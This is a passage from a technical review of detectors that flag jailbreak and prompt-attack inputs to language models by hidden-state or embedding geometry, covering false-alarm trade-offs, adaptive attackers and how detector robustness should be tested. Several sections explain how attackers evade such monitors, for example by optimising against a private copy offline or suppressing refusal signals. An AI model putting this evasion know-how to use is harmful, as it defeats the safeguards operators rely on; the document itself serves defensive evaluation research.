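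In the test on models that accept images, MTK flagged 1.4% of pseudo-malicious inputs with LLaVA and 7.3% with Qwen-VL, while the six other detectors flagged between 11% and 45%. Here too, MTK's reference set included 50 examples from the collection that supplied the test inputs. A fairer test would use pseudo-malicious prompts from a collection not used to build any of the detectors.

### Choosing a threshold

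A threshold that keeps false alarms rare also misses more attacks. Azov and colleagues designed SALLIE for services where false alarms are a serious problem, so they limited it to flagging 0.1% of benign validation examples.

With Phi-3.5, the detector missed about a third of the text attacks in the test and flagged three of 600 benign texts. With SmolVLM2, it missed 60% of the attacks and flagged one benign text. Even if the Phi-3.5 version kept exactly to its false-alarm limit of 0.1%, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in the example of a million prompts. It would catch about 66 of the 100 attacks, so roughly one alarm in 16 would be real.

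The limit on false alarms didn't hold for every kind of benign text. It allowed 14 false alarms across the 14,292 benign texts in the validation set, but 14,042 of those texts were MMLU exam questions, so it mainly controlled how often the detector flagged exam questions. In the test, the Gemma-3 version flagged 11% of benign texts based on Dolly and 7% of those based on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but none based on hotel reviews. The other 250 benign validation texts were harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The detector could flag at most 14 of these, but 250 prompts were too few to represent the range of such prompts on a real service.

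An operator who is worried about missed attacks can lower the threshold. This helps with evasive prompts, whose scores are close to those of benign prompts, but most benign prompts have low scores too. Suppose that benign scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Threshold | Benign prompts flagged | False alarms per million benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | about 1,350 |
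| 2 | 2.3% | about 22,800 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | about 66,800 |
| 1 | 16% | about 158,700 |

Each step down in the threshold flags more harmless prompts than the one before. If 90 of the 100 attacks score above 3 and the other ten score just above 1.5, lowering the threshold from 3 to 1.5 catches those ten and adds about 65,000 false alarms, or 6,500 for each extra attack caught.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens after an alarm. Blocking 65,000 harmless requests would make a chatbot irritating to use, while logging them for later analysis might cause little trouble. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a related point about fraud, that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm leads to a callback before a large payment than when it blocks a routine call. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger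 share of cases. For a language model, that could mean applying the detector only when a prompt would let the model send money or run code.

### A second, slower check

A detector's alarm can also trigger a second check instead of blocking the prompt. Suppose the first detector flags 1.6% of a million benign prompts and all 100 attacks, and a slower check then clears 95% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the attacks. About 800 false alarms and 95 real ones remain, so precision rises from 0.6% to about 11%. However, the second check lets through five attacks that the first detector alone would have stopped.

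Only flagged prompts have to wait for the slower check. In Azov and colleagues' tests, JailGuard, which has a model answer eight altered versions of each input, typically took about 13 seconds. Running it on every prompt would make a chatbot almost unusable, but running it on 1.6% of them would add an average of 0.2 seconds per prompt. People whose prompts were flagged would still wait the full 13 seconds. The operator can also set a lower threshold for the first detector, because flagged prompts are no longer refused automatically. However, the second check can't catch attacks that the first detector misses.

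A language model that judges the prompt is a natural choice for the second check, and TrajGuard already uses one to reduce false alarms. In Azov and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1-Mini flagged none of the 600 benign texts and missed 7% of text jailbreaks and 1% of text injections. But many of the prompts that reach a second check may be pseudo-malicious, unlike typical benign prompts, and SelfDefend's judge flagged 55% of the pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench.

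Many more false alarms remain if both checks make mistakes on the same prompts. If half of the 16,000 false alarms came from pseudo-malicious prompts, and the second check wrongly confirmed 55% of those and 5% of the rest, about 4,800 false alarms would remain instead of 800. Only about 2% of the remaining alarms would be real.

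## Why an attacker who knows the detector has an advantage

Most of the error rates reported so far come from static tests, but an attacker who knows about the detector can keep looking for a prompt it misses. The standard objection to geometric detectors is that the attacker needs only one such prompt, and one probably exists.

Let *W* be the set of prompts that work against the model and *A* the set of prompts that the detector accepts. A static test samples prompts from one part of *W* and counts how many fall in *A*. The attacker needs only one prompt in both sets, so the detector's robustness depends on whether *W* and *A* overlap and, if they do, on how hard it is to find a prompt in the overlap. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe the same asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where a defender has to show that no attack can succeed but an attacker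 needs only one success to show that the defence can fail.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that one working prompt in 1,000 gets past a detector, which corresponds to a true positive rate of 99.9%. If *p* is the chance that a single try passes, the chance that at least one of *n* independent tries passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 0.001, this gives:

| Tries | Chance that at least one passes |
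|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

If each try independently has a small chance *p* of getting past the detector, about 3/*p* tries give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. Against a detector that misses a tenth as many attacks, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many tries, but that may not matter much if a program writes the prompts.

Even if a detector catches all 1,000 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 new attempts would have a 95% chance of getting at least one past the detector.

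The formula assumes that each try has the same chance of passing, whatever happened to the others, but real attempts are often variations on one idea. If a detector catches every prompt from 999 of 1,000 kinds of attack and none from the last, one prompt in 1,000 passes on average, as before. But an attacker who picks one kind at random and tries 3,000 variations of it has a 0.1% chance of success, rather than the 95% the formula gives, while an attacker who tries each kind once is certain to succeed.

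Attackers can also learn from their failures, so the formula is too optimistic for the defender. Suppose a prompt passes only if ten yes-or-no features are all set correctly, and a random prompt has each of them right half the time, independently of the others. Random prompts then pass once in 1,024 tries on average. If the attacker can see a score that counts the correct features, they can correct the features one at a time and need at most 11 tries.

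However, these figures count only prompts that already work against the model. If one candidate in 20 works, and one working prompt in 1,000 gets past the detector, the attacker needs about 20,000 candidates for each success.

### How much freedom a long prompt leaves

A detector that reduces a prompt to a few numbers discards nearly all the information in it. Suppose the detector uses three numbers and can distinguish 10,000 values of each, which gives 10¹² possible combinations. A request that allows two equally good wordings at each of 100 places has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. On average, about 10¹⁸ versions share each combination.

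This calculation shows that an attacker has many versions to try, but not that any of them gets past the detector. All 10³⁰ versions could have nearly the same measurements if those measurements depended only on the request, which every version shares. CurvaLID's measurements depend on more than the request. PromptLID also varies with the choice of reference prompts, and TextCurv with the lengths of the vectors.

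The same freedom exists inside an embedding. If an embedding has 768 coordinates and a detector calculates three smoothly varying numbers from them, there are at least 765 independent directions in which a very small step leaves all three numbers practically unchanged. An attacker can only change words, so they can't move the embedding in whatever direction they like. But most of the ways prompts can differ have little effect on the detector's three numbers.

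Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about detectors that rely on one layer or one fixed direction in the hidden states. Such a detector may easily separate benign prompts from jailbreaks until an attacker optimises against the same representation. The separation then disappears, and the harmful signal can move to parts of the network that the detector doesn't monitor.

High static accuracy doesn't limit the size of the overlap either. Suppose the attacks in a test come from kinds that make up 5% of *W*, and the detector catches all of them. The overlap could still be anything from empty to the other 95% of *W*, and testing a million more prompts of the same kinds would not narrow that range. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that real attacks will inevitably differ from those in a fixed collection, because attackers can invent new ones. In their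 experience, defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break.

### When the objection fails

The objection fails if no working prompt gets past the detector. For a detector that flags every prompt with a score *s* above a threshold *t*, this means that

$$\min_{x \in W} s(x) > t$$

A static test shows how a sample of attacks scores. To catch every attack from someone who knows the detector, the threshold must be below the lowest score that any working adversarial prompt can have, which may be far below any score in the sample. The threshold must also be above the scores of nearly all benign prompts, or the detector will flag too many of them to be useful.

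One good reason to expect such a minimum is that the measured geometry may result from what makes the attack work. In that case the signal is causal, and an attacker who removed the geometry would also disable the attack. The signal is incidental if it only happened to accompany the attacks that researchers collected.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, found that one detector for adversarial images relied on an incidental signal. The detector looked for unusual statistical patterns in the pixels, and it worked well on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each digit is centered in its image, so the pixels along the border are almost always exactly zero. Typical attacks changed these pixels slightly, and the detector responded to those changes, although they were not needed to fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border,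 Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between altered and unaltered images.

A static test can't distinguish the two kinds of signal, because both separate the attacks in the sample from the benign inputs. Researchers could distinguish them by producing many versions of one harmful request, some with high scores and some with low, and checking which ones still work. If 120 of 200 high-scoring versions and 115 of 200 low-scoring ones succeed, the signal is incidental. If only four of the low-scoring versions succeed, the signal is at least partly causal, and the detector forces attackers to use weaker prompts, though those four would still get past it.

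Some signals do even worse than this, because suppressing them should also help the attack succeed. HiddenDetect measures a refusal signal, and the more thoroughly a jailbreak suppresses it, the better the jailbreak should work and the lower its detection score should be.

The most plausible causal signals depend on the content of the answer or of the request, and the request's content has to survive in a form the model can recover. MTK and TrajGuard are both meant to detect this content in hidden states. But their measurements may not always respond to it, because a model may represent the same content in different ways.

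### Applying the test to LID and TextCurv

The original argument for LID was causal. Ma and colleagues expected an image that fools the network to have neighbours from several classes, which raises its estimated LID. If this were true of every successful attack, an attacker couldn't lower the LID without restoring the correct label.

Athalye and colleagues showed that LID detectors can miss attacks that weren't designed to evade them. They tested the detectors on adversarial images that made the network highly confident in the wrong label. The network's accuracy fell to 2% on these images, and the LID detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

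One possible explanation is that an image which the network places firmly in the wrong class has neighbours mainly from that class, so it lacks the mixed neighbourhood that Ma and colleagues expected. Lu and colleagues also found that LID had limited ability to characterise adversarial images when they varied the network's confidence in the wrong label. Athalye and colleagues ask whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial images or a by-product of certain attacks, and their result strongly suggests that it is a by-product. Ma and colleagues told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended LID as a defence.

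The causal argument is even weaker for PromptLID. CurvaLID calculates PromptLID without using the protected language model, so a high value can't be what makes that model comply. High values and compliance could still be correlated if something in the text, such as very unusual wording, caused both. That is plausible for an encoded request, where removing the unusual wording might also remove the attack, but much less plausible for persuasion or role-play.

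A prompt's PromptLID score depends on the reference prompts, so it can change while the prompt and the language model stay the same. If an operator added a thousand harmless role-play scenes to the reference set, a role-play jailbreak might gain close neighbours and a lower score, but it would work just as well as before. PromptLID would be a reliable sign of an attack only if every working jailbreak were unlike the benign prompts the operator happened to choose, and a jailbreak doesn't seem to need to be unlike them to work.

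TextCurv has a similar problem. Its signal is causal only if a jailbreak stops working once its path of words becomes as smooth as a benign prompt's. Nobody has proposed how sharp turns between phrases in a separate network's representations would make a language model comply. A fluent attack has no obvious need to disrupt the flow of meaning, though a gibberish string may.

TextCurv is also an average over the whole prompt, and many different sequences of angles and lengths have the same average. Both of CurvaLID's measurements therefore look incidental, although no published result settles this as Athalye and colleagues' experiment did for images. If they are incidental, an attacker who finds a way to remove the signal can keep the attack, though finding one may be hard.

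### What makes the search harder

An overlap between *W* and *A* helps an attacker only if they can find a prompt in it. This is harder with text than with images. A program can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the result improves, but no word lies a tiny distance from "cat" in the direction of "dog". Nasr and colleagues say that small changes of wording can also have large and unpredictable effects on a language model, so searches that follow gradients are slow and unreliable.

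However, an attacker can search without gradients. A program or a person can write a prompt, see the result and revise it. Automatic methods that needed little compute broke the defences of image classifiers far better than people could. With language models, expert humans still routinely outperform the automatic methods, so the weakness of gradient search is little evidence that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues bypassed all 12 of the defences they studied, most of them in over 90% of attempts, using mainly other kinds of search.

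The attacker also has to preserve the request's meaning, and most random changes that bring a prompt closer to benign ones make it useless to the attacker. But this constraint is looser than the one on an attacker of an image classifier, who usually has to keep the picture looking almost the same. The author of a jailbreak can rewrite the entire prompt, add context or spread the request over several messages, as long as the text still serves its purpose.

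Limits on queries can help more. If a service suspends an account after 20 flagged prompts, and one working prompt in 1,000 passes the detector, an attacker has about a 2% chance per account of getting one through before suspension. They would need about 150 accounts for a 95% chance. But an attacker who can run a copy of the detector can do most of the searching offline, where the limit doesn't apply, and send only the best candidates to the service.

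An attacker may not need an exact copy of the detector, so keeping it secret may not prevent this. In one of Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the attacker and the defender each trained a version of the same detector on separate halves of a dataset. Images made to evade the attacker's version also succeeded against the defender's in 98% of cases, the same rate as against a network with no detector. CurvaLID uses public encoders and public datasets, so an attacker who knew its design could build something similar. How often prompts that evade the copy would also evade the original depends on how much the two trained networks differ.

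Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Designs leak or appear in papers, and they are much harder to replace than passwords. Nasr and colleagues also got past one defence that relied on a hidden prompt, even when their search used no knowledge of the defence.

Some searches are too long to finish in practice. Trying every 128-bit encryption key at a trillion keys per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. But if one prompt in a million passes a detector, a program that tests ten prompts per second will find one in about 28 hours on average. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a day's work on ordinary hardware can overcome it. Making attacks slow and expensive still deters many attackers, but it protects least against those with the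 most resources.

### Detectors without usable gradients

A defence can also defeat a gradient search without reducing the overlap. Suppose a detector flags every prompt with a PromptLID above 10 and reports the exact value. A search could use the gradient to lower this value. If the operator makes the detector report only "flagged" or "passed", the output is constant except for a step at 10, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the detector still accepts the same prompts as before.

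Researchers call this effect gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause it. The calculation may include a step that has no gradient or a misleading one. The defence may use randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Or a very long chain of calculations may make the gradient vanish or become extremely large.

Computing LID involves a step of the first kind, finding a point's nearest neighbours. The gradient shows how the distances to the current neighbours would change, but it doesn't account for other points becoming neighbours as the point moves. Ma and colleagues tried an attack designed to lower the LID of an adversarial image, and it never succeeded, which seems to be good evidence for the detector.

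Athalye and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the result. The attack had no limit on how much it could alter the image, so it could in principle turn the picture into an ordinary photograph of something else. Success was therefore possible, and a success rate of zero showed that the search had got stuck.

Three checks can help show whether a search for attacks is working properly. A search with full access to the defence should do at least as well as one without it, and allowing larger changes to an image should make attacks more successful. A gradient search should also find attacks wherever random sampling does. These checks are useful for prompt detectors too, except that "larger changes" has no obvious equivalent for a text that the attacker can rewrite completely.

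PromptLID and MTK both search for nearest neighbours. MTK then replaces the distances with ranks, which change only when two reference prompts swap places. Small movements of the hidden state therefore usually have no effect on the score, which makes it hard to optimise against directly. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, and MTK kept a true positive rate of 85% against an attack designed to evade it. Few working prompts may be able to pass the detector, or the attack may have been bad at finding them. Testing MTK against a strong attack that doesn't use gradients would help to show which explanation is right.

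A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, even without gradient masking in the usual sense. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to evade a detector that relied on random changes to the network, it caught 60% of their adversarial images. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time.

### The record for images

Many promising defences against adversarial images have failed against attackers who adapted to them. Carlini and Wagner found that an attacker with full knowledge of each detector could evade all ten they tested, although one detector made the attacker change the images considerably more. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They circumvented six of these completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences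 they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

The 2020 result is the most worrying for anyone evaluating a new detector, because nearly all of those thirteen defences had already passed tests against adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that these tests often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without properly adapting it to the new one. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on how hard the testers try to break the defence, and its inventors may not be the people who try hardest.

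The defences in these samples don't seem unusually weak. Carlini and Wagner took the detectors from the first seven papers on the subject, and Tramèr and colleagues chose defences from leading conferences to represent different ideas. But the samples weren't random, and Athalye and colleagues left out defences with mathematical proofs of robustness. They also failed to refute the claims of two defences, both of which train the classifier on adversarial images. The better of the two was only 47% accurate on altered CIFAR-10 photographs, far less than many of the broken defences had claimed.

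### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is at most slightly easier than making a classifier label them correctly, if computing time is ignored. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier.

Here, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust at distance *ε* on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. The theorem is that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance *ε*/2. The share of images on which an attacker can beat this classifier is no larger than the share for the detector.

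The construction works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within *ε*/2 of the altered image for something that the detector accepts, and use that label instead.

Suppose the original image is a cat at position 0 on a line, and the detector is robust at distance 4, so every image between −4 and 4 is either labeled "cat" or rejected. An attacker moves the image to 2, where the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 4 for an accepted image. It will find one, because the original is at 0, and any other accepted image in that range is also labeled "cat". If the attacker could move the image to 3, the search would cover 1 to 5 and might find an accepted "dog" at 5. The classifier is therefore robust only at distance 2, half the detector's distance.

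Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 yields a detector robust at *ε*. The constructions are far too slow to use, because step 2 means searching an enormous number of images, but they don't need any additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a detection claim that implies a far better classifier, even a slow one, should cause suspicion.

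He used the theorem to check 14 published image detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed. For example, Ma and colleagues' LID results on MNIST implied an accuracy of at least 99% at a distance where the best known classifier reached 72%. Ma and colleagues did not claim this, and the figure comes from treating their results on a fixed set of attacks as if they held for all attacks. Readers make the same assumption when they take a static test as evidence of security.

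The theorem doesn't apply directly to jailbreaks. It covers changes up to a fixed size, under a measure of distance for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. One could measure the distance between two prompts by the number of words that differ, but an attacker writing a jailbreak has no reason to limit how many words they change. A single word such as "not" can also reverse a request's meaning, so prompts that are close by this measure may need different labels. In the image setting, the attacker starts from a harmless picture that the detector should accept, while a jailbreak usually starts from a harmful request that the detector should flag.

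The plausibility check does carry over to prompts, where it needs no theorem. If a detector flagged every working jailbreak and almost no benign prompts, an operator could refuse whatever it flagged, and nobody could jailbreak the combined system. A claim that a few geometric measurements achieve this deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to have trained a language model that nobody can jailbreak. It is far more modest to claim that the measurements catch most attacks by people who aren't trying to evade them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful in this way, and static tests are a reasonable way to check that more modest claim.

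## Tests of prompt detectors against adaptive attackers

In the paper that introduced MTK, the detector that ranks a prompt's neighbours at every layer, Zhang and colleagues adapted an attack to evade each of five detectors, including MTK. The four existing detectors caught between 0% and 28% of the resulting prompts, while MTK caught 76% on one model and 85% on the other. The successful attacks prove that the four existing detectors can fail, regardless of who ran the test. MTK's result is harder to interpret, because the attack on it may have been weak.

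### One attack adapted to five detectors

The test assumes a white-box attacker. Zhang and colleagues started from GCG and, for each detector separately, added a second objective of evading that detector. The protected models were Llama2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and each test set had 500 adversarial and 500 benign prompts. They set every threshold to flag 5% of a separate benign sample, and the false positive rate (FPR) in the tests was between 3% and 9%.

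| Detector | Llama2-7B: ASR | TPR | eASR | Vicuna-7B: ASR | TPR | eASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 81% | 4% | 78% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 62% | 0% | 62% | 92% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 67% | 28% | 48% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 57% | 12% | 50% | 81% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 72% | 76% | 17% | 88% | 85% | 13% |

ASR is the share of attacks that worked on the model, TPR is the share that the detector flagged, and eASR is the estimated share that both worked and got past the detector.

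On Vicuna-7B, the four existing detectors flagged almost none of the attacks but 4% to 8% of the benign prompts. Flagging 5% of all prompts at random would have caught more attacks. HiddenDetect and SaP also did worse than random flagging on Llama2-7B.

In the static comparison, all of these detectors except HSF caught more than 70% of GCG prompts that were not designed to evade them. MTK's detection rate on Llama2-7B fell from 95% to 76%, so it missed almost five times as many attacks as before.

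HiddenDetect's failure was predictable, because it measures the refusal signal, and suppressing that signal should also help a jailbreak succeed. The attack adapted to HiddenDetect had the highest success rate of the five on Llama2-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to monitoring a single layer, but HiddenDetect monitored 14 layers in their own experiments. Monitoring many layers therefore isn't enough to stop an adaptive attacker, and MTK's better result must have some other cause.

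### Combining success and evasion

The eASR for MTK on Llama2-7B comes from multiplying the two rates in its row:

$$\text{eASR} = \text{ASR}\times(1-\text{TPR}) = 0.72 \times (1-0.76) \approx 0.17$$

Out of 100 attacks, 72 worked and 24 passed the detector. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of about 17 that did both. This estimate is exact if successful and failed attacks are equally likely to pass the detector, or if the researchers measured the TPR only on attacks that worked. Zhang and colleagues call eASR a joint probability but don't state which attacks their TPR covers.

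If it covers all attacks, anywhere from none to all of the 24 that passed could have worked, so the true rate of attacks that both passed and worked would be between 0% and 24% for MTK on Llama2-7B. The range is much narrower for HiddenDetect, where 81 of 100 attacks worked and 96 passed, so between 77 and 81 did both.

MTK did best despite this uncertainty. On Llama2-7B, its joint rate is at most 24%, while the lowest possible rate among the four existing detectors is 39%, for HSF. The gap is larger on Vicuna-7B.

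### A real conflict or a weak attack

Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack on MTK, each with nine levels of emphasis on evasion, and report all 27 results for Llama2-7B. In the first version, the attack eventually became much better at evading MTK but also much worse at jailbreaking the model. These are four of the nine levels:

| Emphasis on evasion | ASR | TPR | eASR |
|---|---|---|---|
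| Lowest | 62% | 80% | 12% |
| Third highest | 57% | 86% | 8% |
| Second highest | 38% | 52% | 18% |
| Highest | 21% | 29% | 15% |

At the highest level, MTK caught only 29% of the attacks, but only 21% of them worked. The eASR was therefore about the same as at the lowest level.

This is what one would expect if evading MTK made it harder to jailbreak the model. MTK is meant to respond to harmful content in the model's hidden states, and the model presumably needs that content to give a harmful answer. A prompt that evaded MTK by suppressing the content would then also prevent the harmful answer, so the signal MTK detects would be part of what causes that answer.

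But a search that is too short can produce the same pattern. Suppose each goal takes 60 steps and the program stops after 100. It can reach either goal but not both, so shifting effort towards evasion makes the attack less successful. With 120 steps it would reach both, and the trade-off would disappear. Zhang and colleagues gave all the searches the same length, which they considered sufficient, but they don't report whether longer ones did better.

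In the second version of the attack, putting more emphasis on evasion made the search worse at both of its goals, which suggests that the search was weak. More emphasis should have made prompts harder to detect, even if fewer of them worked. Instead, at the seven highest levels, MTK caught every prompt, and the ASR was zero at six of those levels and 5% at the other. Even ordinary GCG prompts, which aren't optimized to evade MTK, do so 5% of the time.

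The third version showed no clear trade-off. The ASR stayed between 54% and 72%, and MTK's detection rate fluctuated between 71% and 95%.

The probable cause is that these attacks targeted MTK's score only indirectly. A gradient search can't work on ranks, so Zhang and colleagues used substitute goals that they expected to lower the score. Against the other four detectors, the search could work directly on the detector's own measurement, and some of MTK's advantage may come from that difference. The researchers made more attempts to find a good attack on MTK than on the others, but more attempts don't help much if the substitute goals are poor.

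Each result may also be based on only a few prompts. Of the 27 detection rates, 19 are below 100%, and 16 of those match a multiple of 1/21 after rounding. About four would match by chance. A sample of 21 prompts at most levels would explain the pattern, although the paper doesn't mention this number and describes test sets with 500 jailbreaks. If the sample was that small, MTK's 76% on Llama2-7B was 16 of 21 prompts, and the true rate could easily be between 55% and 90%. Much of the variation in the third series could then be noise.

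### What an eASR of 17% means for an attacker

Zhang and colleagues report that MTK's detection rate averaged 85% over the 27 results. That average includes the seven levels at which MTK caught everything and the attack hardly ever worked. A real attacker would abandon those levels, so the attacker's best result matters more than the average. That result was an eASR of 19%. The figure in the main comparison is slightly lower, at 17%, because the researchers didn't choose its row by eASR.

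Even 19% is a rate per attempt, whereas an attacker usually wants an answer to a particular request and can try again. A white-box attacker can run the model and the detector privately and use only a prompt that has already beaten both. Suppose someone tried all 27 settings on each request. If the settings always succeeded on the same requests, the attacker would get a working, undetected prompt for 19% of requests. If success at one setting were independent of success at the others, the figure would be about 90%:

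$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{27}(1-\text{eASR}_i)\approx 0.90$$

The truth is probably somewhere between the two, since some requests are harder than others. The published rates can't narrow it down because they don't show which requests succeeded in each setting. An eASR of 17% therefore doesn't mean that MTK protects the model from 83% of what a determined attacker might ask for.

### Conditions that may have helped MTK

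Using GCG as the only base attack probably favours MTK. GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words and adds a string to it. If a detector works by recognising harmful content in the hidden states, such prompts may be the easiest to catch, and an attacker who rewrites the whole request has more freedom. In the static tests on Vicuna-7B, MTK also detected GCG better than SAA, an attack based on hand-written templates, with an AUROC of 0.957 compared with 0.835. An adaptive attack that started from SAA would therefore already be closer to success.

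The threshold, set for an FPR of 5%, was also more lenient than most services could accept. Stricter thresholds catch fewer attacks, as Zhang and colleagues found with ordinary GCG prompts:

| FPR | HSF: attacks caught | HiddenDetect: attacks caught | MTK: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 88% | 95% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% | 93% |
| 2.5% | 30% | 74% | 90% |
| 1% | 19% | 52% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 12% | 3% | 19% |

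At a false positive rate of 0.1%, MTK missed four out of five attacks that weren't designed to evade it. It did better than the other two detectors, but an attacker would have little need to adapt at that threshold.

Both protected models are small and date from 2023. Larger, newer models might represent harmful content more consistently, which would help MTK, or have more ways to represent it, which would help the attacker. The test also leaves out SelfDefend, the language-model judge that was MTK's strongest competitor in the static tests, so it can't show whether measuring hidden states is more robust than having another model judge the prompt.

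Finally, MTK's developers designed the attack used to test it. There is no reason to doubt that they tried to break it, but many image defences have failed after passing their developers' own adaptive tests. The language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed included prompt filters. MTK's developers acknowledge that future attacks might keep a jailbreak among benign neighbours throughout the network.

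### GeoDetect under adaptive attack

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested GeoDetect, their detector for altered images and captions, against an attacker who knows the protected model, the kind of detector, its score and how the operator sets the threshold. The attacker lacks only the detector's exact set of clean reference images and uses a different set instead. This assumption is realistic, since an attacker can often collect similar images.

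The results for attacks that altered only the image were as follows on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The figures are AUROCs, and those after "to" are for the adaptive attack:

| Model | Neighbour distance | LID |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50 version) | 1.00 to 0.68 | 0.98 to 0.84 |
| CLIP (ViT version) | 1.00 to 0.61 | 0.99 to 0.32 |
| ALBEF | 1.00 to 0.51 | 0.95 to 0.72 |
| TCL | 0.96 to 0.51 | 0.91 to 0.77 |

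Neighbour distance fell from nearly perfect detection to little better than guessing. LID held up better on three of the models, but on the fourth its AUROC was 0.32, meaning altered images usually scored as more normal than clean ones. On COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, AUROCs against the adaptive version of the same attack were 0.68 to 0.74 for neighbour distance and 0.84 to 0.93 for LID.

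Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect "remains robust" and still reliably separates altered images from clean ones. That is a fair description of the results for LID on COCO, but not for LID on Flickr30k or for neighbour distance on either collection. They also call GeoDetect robust to a second adaptive attack, which they consider stronger, but this is less reassuring because they used the same word for the first attack.

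Weaknesses in the adaptive test could make GeoDetect look either weaker or stronger than it is. For ALBEF and TCL, the test used reference batches half as large as those in the ordinary test, which may partly explain the lower AUROCs. When the attack targeted the embedding that combines image and text, adapting it to LID made it easier to detect, raising the AUROCs from between 0.74 and 0.85 to between 0.90 and 0.95. As with the second attack on MTK, this suggests that the search was failing rather than that the detector was strong. The comparison also leaves out attack success rates, so it doesn't show how many of the images that evaded GeoDetect still fooled the model.

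### Detectors tested only on existing attacks

Liu and colleagues designed TrajGuard to defend against a grey-box attacker by monitoring the model's hidden states as it writes its answer. They acknowledge that a white-box attacker could in theory steer those hidden states to avoid detection, and they call this an open challenge. The 12 attacks in their main tests are existing methods that weren't designed to evade TrajGuard, so the average defence rate of 95% doesn't measure its performance against adaptive attackers.

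An adaptive attack on TrajGuard could succeed by keeping the answer's score below the threshold, or by setting off the alarm and relying on the language-model judge to clear the answer. Even if the score were hard to evade, the system would be only as robust as the judge. A test would therefore need to attack both parts and report which one failed.

Azov and colleagues describe no adaptive attack in their main tests of SALLIE, a detector that checks whether a prompt's nearest neighbours are known attacks. Their discussion of its limits covers access to the model, calibration and new sources of data, but not attackers who adapt. In static tests, the version for Gemma-3 missed every malicious image from one source, even though the images weren't made to evade it. An attacker could have found this gap by trying several kinds of image, without knowing how the detector works.

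The two sets of altered prompts used to test HyPE, the detector based on distance in hyperbolic space, come from attacks aimed at other targets. One of these attacks moves prompts towards the region that HyPE flags, whereas an attacker who knew about HyPE would try to move them away from it.

### What a convincing test would include

The most useful result would be the share of harmful requests for which an attacker finds at least one prompt that gets past the detector and draws a harmful answer. Testers would have to check both outcomes for the same prompt, instead of multiplying two averages, and run the same attack without the detector for comparison. Suppose an attacker gets harmful answers to 190 of 200 requests from the unprotected model. A detector that reduces that number to 10 adds a lot of protection, but one that reduces it only to 180 adds very little, even if it flags 99% of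 individual attempts.

That number depends on how hard the attacker tries, so testers should report how it grows with the number of attempts. If it is still rising when the test ends, the test was too short. If it levels off well below the number for the unprotected model, that is better evidence that evading the detector really does conflict with jailbreaking the model, although the attacker's search could also be stuck.

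The testers can check for a stuck search in several ways. An adaptive attack should evade the detector at least as often as the ordinary attack it is based on. If the testers no longer require the attack to work on the model, it should evade the detector much more often. It should also beat a deliberately weakened detector, such as a version of MTK that still uses ranks but takes them from only one layer. If the attack couldn't beat that version, its failure against the full detector would be weak evidence that using every layer helps.

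The test should include several kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients and some that rewrite the whole request. Experienced jailbreakers should also take part. The attacks that the detector already misses are a natural starting point. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK misses many jailbreaks of particular kinds when its threshold is suitable for real traffic.

The testers should fix that threshold before the attacks begin, using benign prompts like those the service receives, and report the FPR on a separate sample of them. They should also include a current model of the kind the detector is meant to protect, and attack a simple alternative, such as a language-model judge, with the same effort. The test needs enough requests for a good result to be meaningful. If an attacker fails on all 20 requests in a test, the true success rate could still be about 14%, whereas if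 the attacker fails on all 500, it would be below 1%.

At least some of the testers should be people who gain from breaking the detector, and they need its code and reference data to test it properly. Zhang and colleagues have published the code for MTK, so others can attempt such tests without their help.

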